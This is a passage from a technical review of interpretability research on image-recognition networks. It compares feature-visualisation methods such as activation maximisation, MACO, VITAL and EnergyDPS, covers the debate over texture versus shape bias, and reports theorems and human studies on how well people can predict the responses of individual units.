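### Networks without a short description

A network might be impossible to understand even if every pattern in it were visible. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a programmer can define an object-recognition network in fewer than 100 lines of code, while the trained network has millions of weights. They hold that people understand something only if they can describe it compactly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a comparable set for Go, where any short list of rules leaves out much of what matters.

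They expect image recognition to resemble Go because the world is full of arbitrary facts. A network couldn't work out from general principles that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns often hold them. As evidence, they note that researchers couldn't readily compress ImageNet networks below about 100,000 weights, a small fraction of ResNet-50's 25.6 million but still far too many for a person to take in. They recommend studying what produces a network instead: its architecture, training objective, weight-update rule and data source.

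This is a strong argument against a complete short description, but partial descriptions can still be accurate. An English dictionary is hard to compress, yet anyone can look up a word in it. Lillicrap and Kording said that a useful description would let programmers write a network's weights directly, and they accept that researchers may eventually understand an ImageNet network. *Curve Circuits* later wrote weights this way for one small part of InceptionV1. A hospital also cannot learn what its inherited filters detect from the training recipe alone. When Li and colleagues trained several networks from one recipe, the networks still divided patterns among their units differently.

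Training can sometimes make a network simpler as well. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then suddenly does well on new ones. Measures of its complexity typically fall at the same time. However, the best-known cases involve simple arithmetic, which follows short rules, and there may be no such rules for recognising balloons in photographs.

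Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott extend the argument to any attempt to explain networks from their smallest parts. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking every molecule. They doubt that a paragraph could explain a model whose weights fill terabytes. A summary would also leave out rare cases, where many of the risks arise. The gap is smaller for convolutional networks, but ResNet-50's weights still fill about 100 megabytes, roughly 100,000 times the size of a paragraph.

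Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the research has produced almost nothing of lasting value. They cite units that respond to unrelated things, and Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results. Their criticism of heat maps is too broad, because some methods passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. They prefer to start from patterns of activity across many units, which is close to the search for directions. They object mainly to explanations built up from single units and circuits, and don't claim that networks contain nothing people can understand.

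In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the linguist Christopher Potts (2025) takes a more favourable view of the record, saying that success stories are increasing quickly. Partial understanding can be useful. Zeiler and Fergus improved AlexNet after noticing faults in its first two layers, and a hospital that discovers its network uses the word "portable" has good reason to reject it, even if it knows little else about the network. But finding one fault doesn't show that there are no others. The objection about rare cases is hardest to answer when someone uses an explanation as proof that a network is safe.

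### Texture and shape

Networks may also rely on features that people can name but don't expect. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50's 22.1%. Texture is easy to understand, but someone who saw a heat map highlight the cat would probably assume the network had recognised its shape.

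The bias toward texture came largely from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time.

Two recent studies dispute the original finding. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that texture had an advantage in the mixed images because it also covered the background, while people answered by clicking on icons that showed the objects' outlines. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or shuffled squares cut from the images, using large squares to disrupt overall shape and small ones to disrupt local shape. The table gives the share of original accuracy that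 remained.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |

By this measure, the basic ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of parts, and modern training reduces this dependence. Shuffling also creates false edges between the squares, which may confuse networks more than people, so the 28% figure could overstate the dependence.

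Kim, Lee and colleagues found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that both people and networks often struggled to recognise the mixed images. When convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet label, they identified the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. The researchers built a new test that shows clear shapes and textures in separate images. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 is neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old one. They chose classes that people could easily recognise from shape alone or texture alone, so the new figure may not apply to all of ImageNet.

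Their results also somewhat weaken the case for adversarial training. The old test had suggested that this training makes networks favour shape, but the new one showed no significant change. Features can therefore look more sensible to people even when the network doesn't rely more on shape.

Reliance on particular features also varies with the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on medical and satellite images. Compared with networks for everyday photographs, the medical networks generally depended more on colour and the satellite networks more on texture. All the networks had the same architecture, so these differences came from the images and labels.

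## Whether synthesised images show what a filter does with photographs

Ilyas and colleagues objected that the constraints that make synthesised images look natural may hide patterns the network uses. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) argued in *Don't trust your eyes* that a network may process a synthesised image quite differently from a photograph, even when both strongly activate the same unit. Both objections depend on how researchers make these images.

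### Climbing the gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights to suit its images. Feature visualisation freezes the weights and adjusts the image. The usual method, activation maximisation, looks for the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the unit's activation, $R(x)$ is a penalty for looking unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The procedure starts from random noise. It computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the expression in brackets, moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases it, and repeats:

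$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

The vertical-edge filter from the first section shows how this works. Without the penalty and ReLU, the gradient for each of the nine pixels under the filter is that pixel's weight, which is -1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. With $\eta = 0.5$, each step darkens the left column by 0.5, brightens the right column by 0.5 and raises the activation by 3. If brightness must stay between 0 and 9, the procedure ends with a black left column, a white right column and an activation of 27. The middle column keeps its initial noise because it doesn't affect the activation.

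For a unit in a later layer, the gradient passes back through all the layers below and changes as the image changes. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that the problem is generally non-convex. The procedure may therefore stop at an image that no small change can improve, even though a very different image would activate the unit more.

The user also has to decide what to maximise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, mostly maximised a unit's whole feature map instead of its activation at one position. For classes, they got better images by maximising the class score than by maximising the probability the network calculates from all the scores. Their usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the other classes' scores.

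They prefer optimisation to searching through photographs because optimisation can separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. For unit 3b:379, it separated curves from clocks.

### Why the plain method produces noise

In a deep network, maximising the activation without any constraints produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert consider these closely related to adversarial examples. They don't fully understand the cause, but think an important part is how networks shrink their feature maps. When a 3×3 filter moves two positions at a time, it covers some pixels once, others twice and others four times. The gradient at each pixel is a sum over the filter positions that cover it, so the gradient has a checkerboard pattern even if the unit doesn't detect checkerboards.

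Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels can reduce noise in a synthesised image, as can blurring it at every step, but both also weaken real edges. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such constraints to get more recognisable images.

**Jitter, rotation and scaling.** A second approach is to move the image slightly before each step, so that the procedure looks for an image that works in many positions:

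$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\big[\, a(\tau(x)) \,\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a random shift, rotation or change of size. Suppose stripes one pixel wide raise the activation by 4 when they line up with the weights and lower it by 4 when they are one pixel out. Over many random shifts the two effects cancel, and the procedure has no reason to draw the stripes. A broad edge has almost the same effect after a shift of one pixel, so it survives. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps.

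**The Fourier basis.** Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that cover the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Instead of adjusting pixels, the procedure can adjust the strengths of these waves, scaled so that broad waves are easier to change. Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show the effect. Write them as

$$p_1 = 3s + d, \qquad p_2 = 3s - d$$

where $s$ is their shared brightness and $d$ their difference. If the gradients for the two pixels are 3 and 1, an ordinary step brightens the first pixel three times as much as the second. A step in $s$ and $d$ changes $s$ by 12 units and $d$ by 2, which brightens the pixels by 38 and 34. The two pixels now change almost equally, so the picture develops smoothly.

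Colours need similar treatment because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together. This change of coordinates doesn't move the peaks, but it can change which peak the procedure reaches. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether it mainly speeds up the optimisation or also acts as a constraint. Without it, their images were noisier and took longer to develop.

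**Diversity.** Even a clean image shows only one way to activate the unit. The remedy is to synthesise several images together and reward them for being different. For each image, the method calculates how strongly every pair of units in the layer is active in the same places:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} f_i(x,y)\, f_j(x,y)$$

It then lowers the objective when two images have similar tables $G$. For one unit in InceptionV1, a single synthesised image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and they included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. For another unit, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars, which a single image would not have revealed. However, the diversity term can itself add unrelated details, such as eyes, because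 it favours images that differ from each other.

### Fixing the amount of fine detail

This method worked on networks from the mid-2010s but often failed on deeper ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) compared the spatial frequencies in images synthesised for a vision transformer with those in ImageNet photographs. The synthesised images had far more fine detail, an excess the team did not see in images synthesised for older networks such as VGG.

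Their method, MACO, removes the procedure's control over the amount of detail. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{photos}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

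$\mathcal{F}$ turns an image into waves, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ reverses this. The phases of the waves determine where their crests coincide, and therefore where edges appear. In psychological experiments, people recognise objects mainly from phase, so MACO should still be able to produce a wide range of recognisable objects with the magnitudes fixed. It needs no penalty and only two kinds of random change, added noise and cropping.

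Fel and colleagues synthesised images for the classes of a later version of ResNet and tested them on six other ImageNet networks. The networks recognised the intended class in 82-97% of the images made with MACO, compared with 20-64% of those made with the older Fourier method.

The team also measured how much making the images look natural lowers their class scores. For a vision transformer, removing the random crops raised the average class score of MACO's images from 5.05 to 8.18, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7. Each removal also moved the images further from photographs of the class. The images that activate a unit most strongly are therefore not the most natural ones, and anyone using the method has to choose a compromise between activation and naturalness.

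MACO gives every unit's image the same overall mix of coarse and fine detail, whether the unit responds to clear sky or to fine mesh. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image does not necessarily explain the network, and that showing a spurious feature may require an unnatural image.

### Matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) largely replaces activation maximisation with a search for an image that produces the same distribution of activations as real images do.

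1. It collects reference images. For a class these are random photographs of that class, and for a unit inside the network they are the image patches that activate it most.
2. It runs them through the network and sorts the values in each feature map of several layers from lowest to highest.
3. It adjusts a synthesised image until its own sorted values match the average of the sorted reference values.

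If $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest of $n$ values in the synthesised image's map and $r_{(k)}$ is the corresponding reference value, the error for that map is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(z_{(k)} - r_{(k)}\big)^2$$

Suppose a feature map that responds to eyes has reference values of 0, 0, 1 and 6, because an eye usually fills one part of the picture. An image covered in eyes might produce 6, 6, 6 and 6, giving an error of (36 + 36 + 25 + 0) / 4 = 24.25. Because such an image has a high error, the method avoids the repetition common in older synthesised images. But sorting discards the positions of the values, which may be one reason why VITAL still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

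Reference patches also contain irrelevant things, such as the grass that often surrounds a bird's beak, and matching all the activations would reproduce these in the synthesised image. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the target unit.

To test their synthesised images, Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify each one. They also checked whether the network used to produce each image assigned it to the intended class.

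| Images | CLIP names the class (ResNet-50 images) | CLIP names the class (ConvNeXt images) | ResNet-50 gives the intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69.1% | 65.7% | - |
| VITAL | 66.6% | 63.5% | 99.9% |
| DeepInversion | 29.9% | - | 100% |
| MACO | 12.9% | 7.2% | 29.4% |
| Fourier recipe | 6.7% | 2.8% | 21.3% |

DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses statistics of the network's activations. MACO's scores are far lower than in Fel and colleagues' own test, which used a different version of ResNet and different judges. Still, when an image is made to raise a network's score for a class, that network should at least assign it to that class, and it usually didn't do so with MACO's images.

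VITAL's images are clearly easier to recognise, and people in a user study rated them higher. But recognisability is a poor test of an explanation when the method starts from photographs of the subject it should depict. In the basic version for classes, the matching error doesn't include the class unit's own activation. Changing the zebra unit's weights so that it responds to something else would therefore leave the synthesised image unchanged. The image shows what the earlier layers register in photographs of zebras, but not which of those features the zebra unit uses.

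The link is closer for units inside the network, because the unit determines which patches count as references and how much weight each activation gets. Görgün and colleagues found, for instance, that the units most relevant to "pineapple" seemed to respond to groups of fruit. They took this as a sign of overfitting, because many training photographs of pineapples show them in groups.

### Letting a generator draw the picture

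Another way to get natural images is to use a model that has learned to generate them. Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, fitted a linear map from the last activations of a ResNet-50 to the inputs of StyleGAN-XL, an image generator. They could then raise or lower one unit's activation and see how the generated picture changed. *DEXTER* (2025) learns a text prompt that makes the generator Stable Diffusion produce images that activate chosen units.

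It is hard to tell which details in a synthesised image come from the unit and which from the generator. A generator trained mostly on pictures of dogs on lawns may add a lawn even when the unit responds only to fur. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already warned in 2017 that learned models of images give the most photorealistic results but make it unclear where the details come from. If the generator is guided by text prompts, a feature that is hard to describe is also hard to request.

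Zhou and colleagues, whose work on DINOv3 also examined activation thresholds, proposed a method in 2026 that avoids prompts. They object to the search for a single best image because the most probable case can be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the likeliest single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet nearly every real sequence has around 60. Their method, EnergyDPS, draws samples from a distribution instead:

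$$q_\beta(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ under a diffusion model, $s(x)$ is the feature's activation, and $\beta$ sets how much the activation counts. If 90% of images give an activation of 1 and 10% give 3, the second group makes up 45% of the samples at $\beta = 1$ and 86% at $\beta = 2$. Activation maximisation would show only the second group. Among all distributions with the same average activation, the sampled distribution is the closest to that of natural images, by a standard measure of difference.

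A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, EnergyDPS estimates what the finished image will look like, calculates how to change it to raise the activation, and adjusts the image slightly in that direction.

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and a prompt-based method on 100 random DINOv3 features from a large convolutional model. They set the three methods to reach similar activations, between 15.3 and 16.5 on average. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, MACO 0.42 and the prompt-based method 0.33. Four people also rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared theme, on a scale from 1 to 4. They gave EnergyDPS 2.92 and the other two methods 1.92 and 1.95.

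These scores show that the images are clearer at the same activation, but not that the feature responds to the theme people saw in them when it is given photographs. Zhou and colleagues also concede that favouring natural images may hide unnatural evidence that the model uses. Ilyas and colleagues raised the same objection, which applies to every method that relies on a model of natural images.

Researchers still use the older method. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) adapts it to features inside diffusion models, starting from an image already steered towards the feature. Some of what the final picture shows may therefore come from the starting image.

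### Comparing how a network processes the images

A synthesised image and a photograph can produce the same activation in a unit for different reasons, so Geirhos and colleagues compared how the layers below process the two. They studied the units that give Inception-V1's class scores, because each is meant to detect a known class. They made ten images for each of ten randomly chosen classes with the 2017 method and ran them through the network along with photographs.

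At every layer they measured how similarly the network responded to two images, using Spearman's correlation. This ranks a layer's activations from lowest to highest for each image and then correlates the ranks. They calculated three averages: $S_{\text{same}}$ for two photographs of the same class, $S_{\text{diff}}$ for photographs of different classes, and $S_{\text{syn}}$ for a synthesised image and a photograph of its class. The result for each layer is

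$$\frac{S_{\text{syn}} - S_{\text{diff}}}{S_{\text{same}} - S_{\text{diff}}}$$

If the three averages were 0.21 for $S_{\text{syn}}$, 0.30 for $S_{\text{same}}$ and 0.20 for $S_{\text{diff}}$, the result would be 0.1. A value of 1 means the network processes the synthesised image as it would another photograph of the class, while 0 means a synthesised cat has no more in common with photographs of cats than photographs of pizzas do.

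The result was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good synthesised image may differ from photographs in its simplest features, but argue that it should match them in the middle and later layers, where units respond to parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images.

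To check whether any unfamiliar kind of image would fail this test, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two baselines with other photographs, including a collection of objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. Pairs of photographs from the same class in that collection were still much more alike than synthesised images and ImageNet photographs were, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of subject therefore can't account for the result, though synthesised images may be much stranger than any of these photographs.

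The layout of the images may explain part of the gap. The correlation compares activations position by position (802,816 of them in the largest layer), so two images with the same features in different places can have a low correlation. Photographs of one class often share a composition, such as an aeroplane in the middle with sky around it, while the older recipe tends to repeat its patterns across the picture. A comparison that ignored position would show how much of the gap remains.

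The result also covers only the class scores of a single network. Class scores are computed at the very end, so there are many layers in which the activations from a synthesised image can differ from those from a photograph. A curve detector in mixed3b has far fewer layers below it, and Cammarata and colleagues also checked it with photographs and drawings. The test gives good reason to distrust synthesised images of whole classes made with the 2017 recipe, but it doesn't overturn what researchers learned about curve detectors.

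### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) responds directly to this test. It starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and penalises changes in an early layer's activations:

$$\max_x \;\; a(x) - \lambda\,\lVert f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0)\rVert$$

where $f_\ell$ gives the activations of layer $\ell$. The choice of layer matters. If the penalty applies to pixels, the changes are too faint to see, as in an adversarial example. If it applies to a late layer, the procedure invents new objects. With a suitable early layer, it exaggerates details that are already in the photograph.

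Averaged over all layers, the synthesised images resembled photographs of the class more than those photographs resembled one another. This is partly to be expected, because exaggerating the typical features of a class should make an image more typical. Starting from a photograph also increases the resemblance. With a very large $\lambda$, the procedure returns that photograph almost unchanged, so the result would pass the test without explaining anything about the filter.

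The exaggerated images can help explain a network's mistakes. When one network classified a barber shop as a truck, accentuating "truck" showed that it had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck. But the method can also add misleading features. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the picture changed a great deal, although the iguana had strongly lowered the school-bus score. A viewer could easily conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the animal. To prevent this, the researchers suggest showing the changes only where a heat map indicates that the original photograph contained evidence for the class.

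### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues asked how well a user could predict a unit's activation on other images if a synthesised image really did activate the unit more than any other image could. They assumed that the user is given the images with the highest and lowest possible activation, together with those two activations.

A simple example shows the problem. Let $x$ measure how closely a shape resembles a wheel, from 0 to 1, and consider two units:

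$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\, 2x)$$

| Resemblance to a wheel | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of the first unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Activation of the second unit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. If the procedure returns these two images, the user sees the same pictures for both units. Yet at $x = 0.5$ the first unit is inactive and the second is fully active, so any activation the user predicts there from the pictures will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

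The user could do as well without looking at the pictures. Always guessing halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem states that no method of reading the pictures can guarantee anything better. For every unit $f$ and every rule $D$ that turns the extremes into predictions, there is another unit $f'$ with the same extremes for which

$$\max_x \; |f'(x) - D(x)| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

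Knowing something else about the unit could help, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis under various assumptions.

| What the user already knows about the unit | Can the user predict its activation? | Can the user tell which extreme it is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
| It is made of straight pieces, as ReLU networks are | No | No |
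| It only rises, or only falls, as its inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a single weighted input, plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that the user has no guarantee of even an approximate answer. This is true even for a unit as simple as a weighted sum, as an example with two pixels of brightness between 0 and 1 shows. One unit measures the brightness of the first pixel, and another measures the darkness of the second. A white first pixel and a black second one give both units their maximum of 1, and the reverse gives both their minimum of 0, so the same two images can be synthesised for both units. Yet when both pixels are white, the first unit is at 1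 and the second at 0. A penalty on unnecessary brightness could distinguish the units, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that regularisation may make prediction possible in this simple case.

### How much the theorems rule out

The theorems are worst-case results, showing that a misleading unit can always exist. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a network could easily learn the simple functions in their examples, but they leave open how often training produces misleading units. In experiments, people who see synthesised images predict some responses better than chance. This is consistent with the theorems, since a person's way of reading the images may work for the units in the experiment but not for others, and the person can't know in advance which units it will fail for.

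The theorems also require good predictions for every possible image, including random noise, whereas a radiologist needs them only for scans. A user who knows how a unit behaves on a varied sample of scans has more information than one who knows only its two extremes, and can also measure how often the resulting predictions are right.

Showing real images doesn't by itself avoid the problem. Top-activating images pass the processing test automatically because they are photographs. But two units can have the same five or ten top-activating photographs and respond differently to every other image, so the theorems also apply to top-activating photographs.

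VITAL and EnergyDPS no longer search for a maximum, which puts them outside the exact terms of the theorems. For EnergyDPS there is even a positive result in principle. Rearranging its formula gives

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{q_\beta(x)}{p(x)} + \text{constant}$$

so anyone who knew both distributions completely could work out the feature's activation on every image that the diffusion model considers possible, apart from a constant. In practice people see about four samples, which leave a great deal undetermined. Samples at several values of $\beta$ would show weaker responses as well as strong ones and so fill part of this gap.

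VITAL offers no such guarantee. It would probably do well on the processing test, but that would prove little, because its images are designed to reproduce the activations of real ones. Geirhos and colleagues note a more general weakness of their test. If all cows in the training data stand on grass, a unit may respond only to the grass. A synthesised image of a realistic cow on grass would still pass the test, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Methods that rely on real images are especially prone to this error, since they reproduce whatever tends to occur together in those images.

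### Using the images to form hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network and suggesting hypotheses, but not for confirming them, and always together with other evidence such as photographs from the dataset. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert similarly wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. They used photographs to check what the varied images suggested about the fur unit.

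Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter its synthesised images while leaving its behaviour on photographs almost unchanged. An outside auditor therefore can't treat the images as proof of what the network does. This matters most when a user has reason to distrust the network's supplier.

They also suggest building networks whose units are simple enough for the extremes to be informative. Some early evidence suggests this could help. Across 84 units of Inception-V1, people tended to find units easier to interpret when the gradient changed direction less at the start of the optimisation (a correlation of -0.36). A second measure, based on how straight the whole path was, showed no relation.

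A hospital's choice of method for an inherited network also depends on which images it has. The 2017 recipe needs only the network. VITAL needs suitable reference images, so the hospital would have to choose between ImageNet photographs and its own scans, which could produce different pictures for the same filter. EnergyDPS needs a generator, and one trained on everyday photographs would make the images look more like everyday objects, even if the fine-tuned filter now responds to something that appears only in X-rays.

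## Whether people can predict how a filter will respond

Since 2020, researchers have measured how well people can predict a unit's responses by showing them images that activate it and asking how it will respond to new ones. Geirhos and colleagues proved that the images producing a unit's most extreme responses can't guarantee good predictions of its other responses, but this doesn't establish how well people predict in practice.

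### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task that most later studies use. A participant sees up to nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and, usually, as many that activate it very weakly. The participant then sees two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and picks the one that activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

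The team tested units in Inception V1 and synthesised reference images with Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's 2017 method. They included photographs only as a simple baseline, but the photographs worked better. The ten people in the first experiment chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthesised images and 92% with top-activating photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance.

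Units that looked especially interpretable in published examples were only slightly easier to predict than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant. This is some evidence that published examples are not unusually clear, though ten people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

Photographs were also more helpful in a second experiment, which had 23 participants. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy was 65% if it was synthesised and 73% if it was a photograph. Participants who knew convolutional networks well did no better than those who didn't.

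Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could, so 92% is close to an upper limit. Participants also don't need a precise idea of what the unit detects. If the reference photographs and one of the test photographs show dogs, a participant can choose correctly without knowing whether the unit responds to the eyes, the fur or the whole animal.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

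Synthesised images should have an advantage over photographs when that distinction matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covered. In one copy the square left the activation as high as possible, and in the other it reduced it as much as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

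Crowdworkers chose correctly in 60% of trials with no reference images and in about 67% with synthesised ones. Photographs were just as useful, at 66–67%, as were a mixture of photographs and synthesised images, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1–6% better than the crowdworkers, so lack of effort or experience doesn't explain the low scores.

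People can beat chance without reference images because simple rules work fairly well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible is right 63% of the time, and so is choosing the copy whose covered patch had the least variation. Seeing what activates the unit therefore added only about four percentage points to the accuracy a person could achieve knowing nothing about the unit. Accuracy was near or just above chance for most units, though a few were easy.

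The test may understate what people know. A square of fixed size can't always cover exactly the feature that matters, and for some photographs the two copies produced similar activations. Accuracy tended to be higher when the activations differed more. But these problems affected every kind of reference image, so they aren't evidence that synthesised images are better than photographs at showing what causes a response.

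### Nine networks of different sizes

Both experiments used a network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel applied the original task to nine networks to find out whether newer ones are easier to understand. They had reason to expect this improvement, because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and larger networks have more units, so they may store fewer features in superposition.

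The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from about a million ImageNet photographs to 400 million captioned images. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 randomly chosen units, and 76,000 of the responses passed all the quality checks.

With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They did no better with larger networks or larger datasets, and they were less accurate for ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT) than for GoogLeNet, though most of the differences between networks were not significant. The networks' own accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, so much better classification had not made the units easier for people to predict.

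Synthesised images were less helpful than photographs for all nine networks. The comparison between networks is less certain for synthesised images, because researchers had developed the 2017 method mainly on GoogLeNet. The team automatically adjusted the method's most important settings for each network, but could not redesign the whole method.

With synthesised images, people predicted responses significantly better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes than for an ordinary ResNet-50, and better than for every other network except GoogLeNet. Adversarial training therefore helps people predict responses from synthesised images, as well as making features look sensible. Photographs were still far more helpful for this network, and with them most differences between networks were not significant. The improvement may therefore come from clearer synthesised images rather than simpler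 units.

### What 80% means

A score of 80% sounds high, but people who know nothing score 50%. Suppose that in each trial a person either knows the answer or guesses. If $k$ is the fraction of trials in which they know it, the expected accuracy is

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2p - 1$$

With $p = 0.8$, people know the answer in 60% of trials. They guess in the other 40% and are right in half of those.

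| Task and reference images | Accuracy | Share of trials in which people know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, Inception V1, photographs as references | 92% | 84% |
| Two photographs, Inception V1, synthesised references | 82% | 64% |
| Two photographs, nine networks, photographs as references | about 80% | about 60% |
| Covered patch, synthesised references | about 67% | about 34% |
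| Covered patch, no references | 60% | 20% |

The last row shows a weakness in this calculation. People who saw no reference images couldn't know anything about the unit, yet by this formula they knew the answer in 20% of trials, because any useful clue counts as knowledge.

The choice between two photographs has a similar problem. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* with two of the nine networks. They replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit detects. People should then have scored 50% by guessing, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the ViT.

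Participants could answer correctly by elimination. If the weakly activating references show corn and one of the test photographs also shows corn, the other photograph is probably the answer. A participant who reasons this way has learned that corn doesn't activate the unit, but may have no idea what does.

If $b$ is the accuracy that people reach without useful references, the corrected formula is

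$$k = \frac{p-b}{1-b}$$

The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the ViT. With $b = 0.5$, people know the answer in 66% and 60% of trials, respectively. With the measured baselines, they know it in about 57% for both networks. Colin and colleagues instead subtract each baseline from the score and conclude that the ViT is more interpretable. That ranking depends on the correction method, but ResNet-50's apparent lead disappears either way. Small differences between networks in the 2023 study are therefore weak evidence that one is more interpretable than another.

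### Photographs that activate a unit less strongly

In all these trials, the test photographs came from the extremes of a unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues also ran a harder version for two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and one on captioned images. They kept the same reference images but took the test photographs from less extreme activations, at the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile.

A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, yet accuracy fell sharply at this level and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With synthesised references, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th percentile, and the team didn't test harder levels. The units that were easiest in the original task often lost their advantage, so a high score on that task poorly predicts how well people understand a unit's ordinary behaviour.

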